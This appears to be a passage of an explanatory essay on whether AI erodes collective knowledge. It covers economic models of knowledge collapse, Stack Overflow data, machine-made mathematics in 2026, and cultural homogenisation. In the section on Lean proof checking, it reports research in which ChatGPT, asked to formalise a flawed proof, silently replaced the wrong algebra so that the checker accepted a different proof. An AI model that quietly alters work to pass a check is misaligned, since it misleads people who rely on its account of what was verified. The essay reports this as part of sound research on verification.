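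The turning point exists because advice that is already good can improve only a little, while each further loss of general knowledge does more damage as less knowledge remains. Acemoglu and colleagues show that this holds even when people are not responsive enough for a stable collapse. In that case, welfare approaches zero only as accuracy increases without limit. As Kallel and El Louadi complain, the paper does not support claims in popular summaries that more accurate AI is always worse or that the destruction of human knowledge is mathematically guaranteed.

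The AI's advice stays accurate throughout, but it becomes useless because nobody has the general knowledge to combine with it. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) describes a different problem, in which the AI itself deteriorates because it trains on material that earlier versions produced. In this model, people who each make a rational choice to use the AI still end up worse off together.

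Kallel and El Louadi say the theory's most distinctive prediction is that AI advice will eventually get worse. But the formal model of Acemoglu and colleagues holds the quality of advice fixed, so it could still be right even if the advice stayed as good as ever. A better test would be whether people with equally good advice start making worse decisions because they understand less of the field.

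### Who else could keep the stock alive

The basic model includes neither machines that make discoveries nor people whose job is to make them. Acemoglu and colleagues add the machines in an extension about *synthetic data*, which AI systems generate and learn from without new human work. Synthetic data can contain real discoveries where a computer can check the results, as in games, formal proofs and the search for faster algorithms. The extension adds a fixed machine contribution to *C* in every period. In the invented example, a machine contribution of 0.1, a tenth of what people originally supplied, keeps the stock of knowledge at about 1.4 even if people contribute nothing, though more accurate advice still reduces how much survives.

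Kallel and El Louadi think the model's weakest assumption is that AI creates no general knowledge, and they cite AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Their objection applies only to the basic model. The extension already allows machines to contribute, so the disagreement is about how much. Derivative machines would add little or nothing, but if inventive machines added more than people ever did, the stock of knowledge could grow while nobody in the community had an idea of their own. That future would look the same as a healthy one in the model, which measures how much people know and not who discovered it.

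AI could also make it easier to share discoveries, for example by turning a doctor's rough notes into a case report. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a system that improves both personal advice and the pooling of knowledge. As the AI becomes more accurate, people's effort falls exponentially, so the stock of shared knowledge still tends to zero unless pooling capacity grows fast enough to compensate. Even exponential growth in that capacity may not be enough.

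Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations. Its people each live for one period and learn only for their own purposes. Real populations include older people who have learned a great deal and spend much of their time teaching it to others. Robbins draws on work by the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes and colleagues, who link the evolution of long human lives to grandmothers' help in raising children. An expert who teaches for the sake of her students has no reason to stop because AI has made personal answers easy to get. Robbins notes that such people have the same effect in the equations as synthetic data, and that even a few of them would keep the stock of knowledge above zero.

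In the invented example, contributions at a hundredth of their original level keep the stock above zero, at about 0.44, where people get the general part of a decision right about half the time. Experts also need replacing as they retire, and if Ide is right that automation removes the work juniors learn from, there will be fewer people to replace them. Robbins proposes permanent posts in which senior practitioners check AI output and use its errors to improve standards. Those posts would protect knowledge over generations only if someone also trained the next people to fill them.

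Effort could also move elsewhere instead of disappearing. If AI spares programmers from routine bugs, they may tackle harder ones and publish what they find. Kallel and El Louadi argue that this could even increase what people contribute. They say the model's main mechanism would fail if such a shift were widespread.

Failure might also lead people to start learning for themselves again. Rogers' paradox is the finding that a population may not benefit from being able to copy others easily, because people who copy don't track changes in the world themselves. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), Collins and colleagues simulated people who could also learn from an AI system. The paradox persisted unless people relearned things for themselves after a copied answer failed. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, people instead respond to poor general knowledge by trying less.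 Both reactions seem realistic. When nobody understands a patient's disease, one doctor may give up, while another may see a chance to be the first to explain it.

### What happened on Stack Overflow

The best evidence that people now contribute less comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask and answer questions in public. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares what happened there after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 with what happened on four sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. Two were programming sites, one in Russian and one in Chinese, whose users had no official access to ChatGPT. The other two were about mathematics, which ChatGPT was bad at then.

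Six months later, posting on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 percent relative to the other sites. The fall averaged 15 percent over the six months because people took up ChatGPT gradually. Weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000. They had been falling since 2016, but by only about 7,000 a year.

Novices and experts reduced their posting by similar amounts, and readers' votes on the remaining posts barely changed. But Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found that the fall in posting came mainly from newer users. So the two studies disagree about how much expertise the site lost.

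Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, studied Stack Overflow over a longer period, using more than two million questions from 2020 to 2025. They had an AI system sort a sample of 54,600 by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33 percent of the total before ChatGPT to less than 7 percent three years after its release, while advanced questions rose from 15 to 54 percent. The shift away from basic questions happened mainly in popular topics, where AI systems had the most material to learn from.

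This fits the idea that people leave easy problems to AI and spend their time on hard ones, but the figures are shares of a shrinking total. If the total number of questions fell by more than about 72 percent, programmers were asking fewer advanced questions than before, even though these made up more than half of all questions on the site. The loss of easy questions may matter too, because although many would have added little to what was already on the site, answering them is one way for newcomers to start contributing.

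Wikipedia may show a similar pattern. Acemoglu and colleagues cite *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) as evidence that people read and contribute to Wikipedia less on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

Some of the missing discussion may have moved elsewhere. Burtch and colleagues found no decline in Reddit's communities for software developers up to March 2023, although that was only four months after ChatGPT appeared. Kallel and El Louadi add that programmers may now do their reasoning in private chats or on their employers' internal pages, where researchers can't see it.

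The effect on general knowledge depends mainly on who can use the discussion in its new place. A thread on Reddit is still public, while a page on a company's internal site helps only the people who work there. A conversation with a chatbot belongs to the firm that runs it, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out. Other people may benefit if the firm uses it to train a later model, but they can't look it up, correct it or build on it as they could with a public answer. None of these studies measures how much of the discussion went to each place. They also don't show the rest of the spiral, in which programmers know less about their field and so have less reason to learn.

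### Less precise advice and better pooling

One remedy Acemoglu and colleagues consider is to make AI advice less precise on purpose, so that people still have a reason to work things out. If the stock of knowledge had fallen too low, a regulator would first suspend the advice completely while people rebuilt that knowledge, then allow advice again, but only up to the accuracy that gives the highest long-run welfare.

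The plan depends on acting early enough. If people are highly responsive and the stock of shared knowledge is already very low, that stock drifts to zero even without AI. The calculation also uses only the long-run average, so it gives no weight to people who have to manage without advice during the suspension.

The best accuracy may also be dangerously close to the tipping point, the accuracy at which knowledge collapses. In very large communities, the ratio of the best accuracy to the tipping point approaches 1/α. A stable collapse requires α to be below 1.25, so the best accuracy would be more than 80 percent of the tipping point. A regulator who had to guess at α could easily set the accuracy too high.

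Kallel and El Louadi doubt that anyone would adopt such a policy. If only one company made its product worse, it would lose customers to its rivals. An international agreement would have to define accuracy and check that countries complied. They see more hope in rules for particular professions, some of which already restrict how people may give advice. Even there, a hospital that blurred its AI's recommendations would be harming today's patients for the sake of later ones. In education, giving hints instead of answers may be a gentler way to keep students making an effort, as the trial with Turkish students suggests.

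The other remedy is to pool human knowledge better. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) gives public forums, professional networks, open repositories and internet search as examples. In the model, better pooling always makes people better off and lets a community tolerate more accurate AI, because each person's work adds more to the shared stock and the larger stock makes further work more worthwhile. Once a community is large, however, the accuracy it can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of its pooling capacity, so each tenfold increase in capacity raises that limit by about the same amount.

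Someone also has to pay for the pooling. The economist Thiemo Fetzer argues that markets reward predictions about particular people and cases but pay too little for checking claims and repeating studies. In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, he calls for universities, public agencies and community bodies to do this work. This wouldn't require AI companies to weaken their products, as a cap on accuracy would, but Fetzer expects resistance from those that profit from private data.

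AI systems could do some of the pooling themselves, but they can end up counting the same evidence again and again. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who begin with some evidence of their own and then repeatedly average their beliefs with those of the people they listen to. An AI system trains on everyone's beliefs and gives them back a weighted average. People adjust their beliefs towards that average, and the system then trains on beliefs that already reflect its earlier output.

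Suppose one group is twice as large as another, and people listen almost entirely to members of their own group. The larger group should have two thirds of the influence, in line with its size, but without any AI it ends up with nearly 80 percent. An AI system that updates quickly learns this distortion and passes it back to both groups. Its designers could give the smaller group extra weight, but the right amount depends on how separate the groups are and how much each relies on the AI.

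Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues prove that some choices of weights improve on having no AI across the whole range of societies they consider, but practically none do if the system updates faster than a certain threshold. A faster system could still help in a particular society, but its designers would need to know that society in detail to choose weights that work.

Specialised systems avoid much of the problem. If doctors know medicine first-hand and farmers know soil first-hand, one system trained on doctors' beliefs about medicine and another trained on farmers' beliefs about soil would improve what everyone knows about both subjects. A single system that weighted people's beliefs the same way on both subjects would leave knowledge of at least one subject worse than the specialised systems would, because favouring doctors is right for medicine but wrong for soil. A real AI model might learn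 to give more weight to different people on different subjects, which would weaken this result.

The benefit of specialised systems also depends on everyone having some evidence of their own at the start. If doctors have stopped investigating because AI gives them answers, a system trained on doctors' beliefs has little new evidence to pool.

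## Would science stall, or go on without human understanding?

Adding to shared knowledge is the main work of scientists, while doctors and programmers do it as a by-product of other work. If scientists stopped having ideas of their own, science might stall, or machines might carry it beyond what people could understand. A formal model gives a rough idea of how quickly science would slow down. Researchers have measured some differences between scientists who use AI and those who don't, and mathematicians spent the last months of 2026 examining hundreds of results that a machine produced. Claims about what would happen to people's understanding rest mostly on argument.

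### How much research it takes to keep ideas growing

A common economic model treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that research productivity was falling in every area they examined, even as the number of researchers rose. Doubling the density of computer chips, for example, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

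A more detailed version of the model separates research effort from the ideas people already have:

growth rate of ideas = θ · *S*^λ · *A*^(−β)

*S* is research effort and *A* is the stock of ideas, which economists infer from how much people can produce with the same labour and equipment. θ is a constant for how productive research is in general. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, while a smaller λ means researchers partly duplicate one another's work. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the stock grows.

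Suppose λ is 1, β is 3 and research effort grows by 4 percent a year. In the long run, ideas then grow by about 1.3 percent a year. At that rate, each year's new ideas make the next ones about 4 percent harder to find (three times 1.3). This cancels out the extra effort, so research has to keep expanding for ideas to keep growing at the same rate.

The table starts from that pace, counts today's stock of ideas as 1, and shows what happens to the stock under four assumptions.

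| Research effort from now on | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's effort grows 4 percent a year | 1.40 | 1.95 | 3.79 |
| People's effort stays level | 1.26 | 1.44 | 1.71 |
| People's effort shrinks 4 percent a year, and machines add nothing | 1.18 | 1.23 | 1.26 |
| The same, but machines add effort equal to 1 percent of people's today, growing 10 percent a year | 1.19 | 1.35 | 4.48 |

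If people's research effort shrinks by 4 percent a year, all the research they will ever do adds up to only 25 years' work at today's level. The stock of ideas can therefore never grow by more than 26 percent. Derivative machines could still help the remaining researchers, for instance by finding forgotten papers. If such help doubled the researchers' productivity, the limit would rise to 44 percent.

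In the last row, machine effort counts as much as human effort. For the first 25 years, the stock of ideas is almost the same as if the machines added nothing, so people living through it might think science was stalling. Eventually the stock grows by 3.3 percent a year, with almost no people doing research.

All these numbers are illustrative. The equation also adds the two kinds of effort as if machines could do every part of research. If people remain slow at some necessary step, such as running medical trials, faster machines would add less than the table suggests. Requarth's *AI won't fix a broken system* quotes a comparison with adding lanes to a highway when the delay comes from a tollbooth. In the equation, the stock of ideas also grows the same way whether or not anyone understands them.

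### Scientists who use AI

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in Nature in 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. A language model trained for the study identified about 311,000 that used AI, based on their titles and abstracts. Most of the period predates chatbots, and scientists mainly used AI to find patterns in data. Since people asked the questions, the study is evidence about something close to derivative machines.

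Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. The teams behind AI papers had fewer junior members, 1.99 on average compared with 2.89 for other teams. This fits Ide's concern that automation removes the work through which newcomers learn, although junior scientists who used AI led their first project 1.37 years sooner.

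Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics with a model that places papers on similar subjects close together in a mathematical space. Batches of AI papers covered a range 4.63 percent narrower than batches of other papers, and the difference appeared in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields. Papers that built on the same AI paper also engaged with one another 22 percent less than papers that built on the same non-AI paper. These results suggest that many scientists were working on the same popular problems without taking much notice of each other.

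The amount of available data best predicted where scientists used AI, and a topic's popularity and funding hardly mattered. Scientists chose their own questions, but they may have been strongly pushed towards whatever someone had already measured. Hao and colleagues worry that this draws attention away from questions about the origins of natural phenomena, where data are scarce.

The study can't show that AI caused any of this, as its authors acknowledge. Ambitious or well-connected scientists may have been quicker to take up AI. The advantage remained when scientists with similar early careers were compared, but that comparison can't account for every difference between them. AI may have narrowed the range of topics by drawing scientists away from other subjects, or those who already worked on data-rich subjects may have found it useful. Telling which would require knowing what the same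 scientists would have studied without AI. AI papers were only 0.75 percent of the total, so a narrower range among them may not have narrowed science as a whole, though their share is growing fast.

### What machines have discovered in mathematics

The evidence about inventive machines is strongest in mathematics, although some early claims were false. In 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the man who runs the website listing the problems replied that "open" meant only that he did not know a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, which is useful work but does not require a machine to have ideas of its own.

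The results of 2026 are harder to explain in this way. As Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports, OpenAI announced in May that a model had solved a problem Erdős posed in 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September, it said its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. This is one of seven "Millennium" problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The agents' proof is meant to show that the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid can break down after a finite time.

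OpenAI gave the same unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and on 6 October it released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that experts had failed for decades to solve many of them, and that the average solution took only as much computing as three hours of reasoning with OpenAI's public models. If each group answers one problem, the model solved about 9 percent of them. OpenAI has not said which problems the model failed to solve, so outsiders can't tell what kind of problem is beyond it. Willison (2026) noticed a similar omission when the company published ten earlier results in the summer.

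Mathematicians have checked only part of this work. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the other two, and that OpenAI revised 14 more. Seventeen faulty manuscripts out of 722 is not many, but that counts only those in which someone had found errors by then, and the unchecked manuscripts may contain more.

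Some of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In October, Hindustan Times counted 127 solved problems with a Lean version, about a third of the total. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) put the proportion at about 42 percent of the main results, perhaps because OpenAI had been adding more Lean versions. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs without a Lean version.

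Even if many of the unchecked papers turn out to be wrong, the rest would be enough to count as invention. A Lean proof doesn't rule out an earlier solution in a forgotten paper, but one is unlikely for the most famous of these problems, which specialists had watched closely for decades. Machines can therefore probably already invent in mathematics. But mathematics is also the subject where a computer can most easily check an answer, so success there is weaker evidence of what machines can do in biology, where checking an answer usually takes an experiment.

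### Who chose the problems and who had the ideas

In most cases, people seem to have chosen the questions. The blogger thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model was prompted to solve each problem even if nobody had done so before. Commercial rivalry also affected the choice. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for the Millennium problems only after hearing that its rival Anthropic had solved at least one.

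But several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself. They told Scientific American that these were too specific, or too contrary to what experts believed, for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model showed part of the first of the four abilities, choosing a question, as well as the second.

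Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. The company denied it. As in Boden's case of the girl and the ravelled sleeve, the credit depends on how much had already been supplied, there by an adult. One could ask the adult, but OpenAI's model is unreleased, and the company has published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the October results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports Sutherland's advice to treat claims that a single agent solved a problem from a single prompt as unverified until others can repeat them.

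A correct answer can also come from familiar methods. Twenty-eight winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, wrote an open letter warning that AI companies could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, new questions or understanding. More than 8,000 other mathematicians have signed it. But OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its result on Erdős's distances has already inspired further work. If mathematicians outside the company confirm this, at least one machine result has opened a new line of inquiry.

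### What a computer checks when it checks a proof

People can have a result without having checked it. When the proof checker Lean accepts a proof, the theorem as written in Lean follows from its assumptions, and nobody has to read thousands of lines to be confident of that. People can rely on the check even if the machine that produced the proof is unreliable, because they built Lean separately and understand how it works. But they can easily overestimate what else the check establishes.

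As a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) wrote a bad proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. Their proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked ChatGPT to turn the proof into Lean, it silently replaced the wrong factors with the right ones, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true, but someone who thought Lean had confirmed the original proof would have learned the wrong algebra.

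They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One estimate in the written paper uses four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version uses five and so proves something weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code reaches a different bound by a different argument. This can easily happen when an AI system keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it, because that process doesn't reward staying close to the original.

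Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have found two distinct proofs. But people trying to learn how the problem was solved will read the paper, and no computer has checked the proof in it.

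A computer also can't tell whether people are describing the theorem correctly. In October, OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underpins much of particle physics, exists as a consistent mathematical object. Peter Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the Lean code proves a weak kind of existence, which the official statement of the Millennium problem explicitly excludes unless the theory also has further properties. If he is right, the computer checked a true theorem, but a weaker one than the company announced, and it took someone who knew the field to notice.

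### Checking by experiment

In the natural sciences, experiments can check some results that people don't understand, much as Lean checks proofs in mathematics. If an AI system designed a new heart drug, doctors could give it to half their patients and find out whether it worked without knowing why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain.

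A drug trial provides little evidence about patients unlike those who took part, or about what happens when patients also take a drug that didn't exist at the time. Understanding lets people rule out most possibilities without testing them. For example, a doctor who knows that a gut bacterium breaks down a drug can guess which other drugs might fail in the same patients, and which patients are at risk. An AI system might make those predictions better, but doctors who didn't understand its reasons would need another trial to check each one, and trials take years and need patients.

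Someone also has to decide what the trial measures. If the drug lowers blood pressure but leaves patients too tired to walk, it will look like a success in a trial that records only blood pressure. People can decide what to measure without being able to design a drug, but they need to know enough about the disease to think of measuring tiredness.

### A science that people can't follow

In *Catching crumbs from the table*, a one-page story written as a journal editorial, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2000) imagined a science that advances without ordinary people. "Metahumans", whose parents had them genetically altered as embryos, have taken over research. They share findings through a direct brain-to-brain link that other people can't use. The journal has not received a report of original human research for 25 years. At first it published translations of metahuman work, but even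 brilliant readers found these baffling.

The remaining human scientists now interpret the work of metahumans. Some decipher old metahuman publications, and experiments have confirmed one decipherment. Others take metahuman devices apart to learn the principles behind them. A third group studies metahuman laboratories from a distance, including a particle collider under the Gobi Desert. They detect its emissions with a portable metahuman instrument that they don't understand.

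In the story, people still have all four abilities to some degree. They choose what to decipher, form hypotheses about what it means, test them and use what they learn. In Boden's terms, much of what they discover is new to them but not to history. They are safer in one respect than people who depend on machines for hypotheses, because they interpret what they find themselves. The neutrino detector is more worrying. An instrument people don't understand can still be reliable, but they would have little chance of noticing a subtle fault.

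Mathematicians have started to interpret some of the AI-generated results themselves. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it in the bin. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that an independent group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on its releases called publication only a first step towards human understanding. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on the results.

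Unlike Chiang's scientists, mathematicians can use the machines to help them understand. Woit reports that within hours of the release of the Yang–Mills code, other groups were using AI agents to write explanations of it. A discovery made by a machine need not stay obscure. A good explanation might let a student understand in a week what would have taken a mathematician years to find. But explanations may also make people feel they understand when they don't.

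In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett (2024) describe three errors that scientists may make when they use AI. They may think they understand a phenomenon in depth because an AI system predicts it well. They may think they are considering every possible hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI tools can test. And they may think an AI system is objective, although it reflects its data and the choices of the people who built it. Messeri and Crockett argue that if most scientists come to rely on the same tools, fewer will work differently enough to notice these errors.

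They base their argument on psychological research into how people overestimate what they know, and do not measure how often scientists make these mistakes. Hao and colleagues' findings fit the second mistake, since a scientist surrounded by data-rich topics could easily take them for the whole field. But those findings concern what scientists studied, not what they believed about it.

There is a simple way to tell real understanding from the feeling of it, which is to take the AI away and ask the person to explain the result, apply it to a new case or say what would show it to be wrong. This is the same test as being able to defend an idea. Someone who passes it understands the result even if a machine found it first. People could therefore have a great deal of understanding and very little independent original thought, at least for a while. (Whether understanding matters for its own sake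 is a separate question.)

### Knowing what to ask next

Understanding an answer often suggests the next question, and so does failing to find an answer. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) quotes Jordana Cepelewicz, mathematics editor of Quanta Magazine, as saying that mathematicians pose problems because they lead to "interesting journeys", while AI models "just skip to the end". People who struggle with a problem may invent tools and find connections that matter more than the answer.

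How much this matters depends on whether the machines can come up with good questions themselves. Training a model to prove theorems is relatively easy because a computer can check each attempt. No program can immediately check whether a question is worth asking, since that may depend on what people make of the answer decades later. This is a reason to expect machines to improve faster at answering questions than at choosing them. It isn't conclusive, though, and the suspicion that OpenAI's model posed some of its own problems counts against it.

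For now, machines depend largely on questions that people have already asked, and could use them up quickly. Before the October release, the mathematician Terence Tao predicted in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that AI systems would soon work through thousands of conjectures. If people then stopped posing new ones and machines could not do so instead, mathematics could stall soon after the most productive period in its history. The idea-production equation can't represent this, because it treats finding questions and answering them as the same kind of effort.

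Researchers may already be sharing fewer new questions. According to The Week, some have stopped listing open conjectures at the end of their papers so that AI companies can't collect them, and others publish early because they fear a machine will reach the result first. Withholding a conjecture protects its author's chance of solving it, but also hides it from a student in another country who might have had the right idea. Like the programmers who stopped posting on Stack Overflow, each researcher has a sensible reason to share less.

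Students may also see no point in entering the field. Learning to ask a good question in mathematics takes years. A young person can still find that worth doing when a machine could answer the question in three hours, just as people still learn chess. But a university that pays mathematicians mainly for new theorems has less reason to hire them, and if it stops, fewer people will know which problems the machines should try next.

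## Would culture become more uniform?

People who take their ideas from a few similar machines could lose cultural variety even if each idea is good. A proof would still be right or wrong if every mathematician relied on the same machine, but there is no such test for what a novel should be about or how a town should celebrate the harvest, and part of the value of culture is that people answer these questions differently. Researchers use the term *homogenisation* when the works or ideas of different people become more alike. Experiments have measured it in short tasks, and a few studies have found it in real writing and art. Claims about its effects over generations rest on models and argument.

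### How machines take part in culture

Researchers who study cultural evolution define culture as information that people learn from one another and that can affect their behaviour. Culture changes through *variation* (people come up with different songs, tools and beliefs), *transmission* (they pass these on) and *selection* (some become more common than others). *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from Europe between 1300 and 1600. Gunpowder from China brought a new kind of warfare (variation), the printing press spread texts (transmission), and renewed interest in Classical art changed what people admired (selection).

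They argue that machines now take part in all three processes. An image generator that draws an armchair in the shape of an avocado adds to variation. A chatbot that explains a proverb to a child transmits culture. A recommender system, which ranks books or songs for each user, takes part in selection, because people can't adopt something they never come across.

Any of these can make a culture more or less varied. Brinkmann and colleagues note that people have used language models to help revive nearly extinct languages. But models handle a language badly if they were trained on little text in it, so using one to edit texts in a minority language may make them less distinctive.

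When the three processes are separate, one can make up for another. A strange novel that no critic likes may survive because a few readers lend it to their friends. But if the same AI system suggests the plot, edits the text and recommends the finished book, its bias towards familiar stories could affect every stage.

### How much more alike the work becomes

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. One group worked alone, a second could ask GPT-4 for one starting idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI. Writers who could ask for up to five ideas scored 8.1 percent higher for novelty than those who worked alone. The gain was largest among the least creative writers and small among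 the most creative.

But the stories in the AI groups were also more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of its group was 0.87 points higher with one AI idea, and 0.72 points higher with up to five, than without AI. Scores in the group without AI covered a range of only 8.1 points, so each increase was about a tenth of that range.

In *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), Alwin de Rooij and Michael Mose Biskjaer pooled 61 measurements from 19 studies. They found that people using AI produced more similar work than people working alone, by an average of 0.334 standard deviations, which they describe as a small effect. If similarity scores follow bell curves, a random score from the AI users would be higher than a random score from the others about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if AI made no difference. Selective publication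 of positive results did not explain the effect.

The preprint of the same review, *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, reports that the effect was strongest when people were generating ideas for a defined problem. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, gives improving public transport as an example. Ideas converged less when people listed creative uses for a paperclip, a more open-ended task. The review also found a small loss of variety in essays and art produced after AI tools became common, but it drew on few studies of this kind.

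Culture could become more uniform even if people used different AI systems rather than all using ChatGPT. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave creativity tests to 102 people and 22 language models. They based their main results on seven models from seven developers, so that several models from one company would not distort the comparison. Individually, the models did about as well as people, but their answers were much more similar to one another than people's were. In the table, 0 means that two sets of answers have the same meaning, and higher numbers mean they are less related.

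| Test | Average distance between two models | Average distance between two people |
|---|---|---|
| Creative uses for an everyday object | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| A chain of words, each prompted by the last | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Ten words as unrelated as possible | 0.67 | 0.82 |

Models from Meta's Llama family were hardly more alike than models from different companies. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

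### Similar words and similar ideas

Two essays can make the same argument in different words, so a measure of wording can miss the similarity that matters most for original thought. Wenger and Kenett checked whether similar phrasing explained their result. When they counted only one-word answers, the gap on the everyday-object test was smaller but still present, at 0.71 for the models and 0.85 for people.

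Outside the laboratory, *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, compared the personal statements of 372,793 college applicants from before and after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The later essays used more varied words, but their ideas were more alike, both within each essay and from one applicant to another. Controlled experiments showed that using AI can cause this pattern. Readers rated the later essays as more creative because of their varied vocabulary, even when they considered many essays together.

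People's wish to be distinct may not keep a culture from becoming uniform. A college applicant has every reason to stand out, but she sees only her own essay, so she can't tell whether it resembles the others. If an admissions officer who has read a hundred of them also mistakes new wording for new ideas, neither of them has a reason to change anything.

Varied wording is also useful because it carries information about the writer. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) describes research in which language models polished Reddit posts, news articles and personal essays. Afterwards, it was harder to predict a writer's politics, personality, gender or age from the text. Polishing could also hide early signs of Alzheimer's disease, such as repetition and simplified grammar. But a writer whose style has become more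 ordinary may still have the same ideas.

### Which ideas drop out

Average similarity doesn't show which ideas have disappeared. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, asked language models for the best way to deal with climate change, using 64 phrasings and repeating each 50 times. They compared models trained only to predict text with versions that had also gone through *post-training*, which includes learning from people's preferences. Post-training made the answers less varied.

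The odds of an answer mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times as high in the large post-trained models as in the small models without post-training. If renewables appeared in a tenth of a small model's answers, that increase in odds would put them in about five sixths of a large post-trained model's answers, or about eight times as often. Proposals for political change or a different economic system became rarer. In answers about poverty and homelessness, post-training made proposals for universal basic income more common and proposals for reforms affecting landlords less common.

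Some narrowing is desirable, since post-training also removes errors and abuse, and renewable energy may be a good answer. But someone who asks only once may never learn of other proposals.

The ideas that remain also come disproportionately from certain groups. According to Sourati and colleagues, models asked for opinions tend to reproduce the views and style of Western, liberal, wealthy and highly educated men. In an article about their work, USC Dornsife reports that models often use American or European examples, such as US holidays, when answering questions in other languages. Moon and colleagues found that the shift in college essays was strongest among applicants from minority groups. AI may have pulled these applicants towards a majority style, or they may have used it more.

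### What repeated copying does

A small loss of variety could grow if each generation learns from the one before, leading to what Peterson calls knowledge collapse. Peter and colleagues explain that AI is becoming easier to consult than alternatives such as libraries, so people are less likely to meet ideas outside what AI usually offers. A rare idea may still be in a book, but it drops out of circulation if nobody looks for it.

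AI models can lose rare ideas too. *Model collapse* is the loss of rare features when each model in a series is trained on the output of earlier ones. Chance alone can cause it. Suppose a dialect word appears in one sentence in 10,000, and a model reproduces that proportion perfectly. If a second model trains on 10,000 of the first model's sentences, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them contains the word, in which case the second model can't learn it or pass it on.

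*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) cites research showing that models trained on the output of other models represent the original material less faithfully. According to *The Variance Paradox* (Ghafouri, 2025), variety falls quickly once machine-made text dominates the training material. The effect therefore depends on how much human work remains in that material.

Suppose the ideas in a culture follow a bell curve, with ordinary ideas in the middle and unusual ones at either end. In each round, people copy the existing ideas but drop those more than two standard deviations from the middle, and the copies form a narrower bell curve. One round removes less than 5 percent of the ideas and reduces the standard deviation to 88 percent of its original value. After five rounds, it is about 53 percent of the original, and it keeps shrinking towards zero with further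 rounds.

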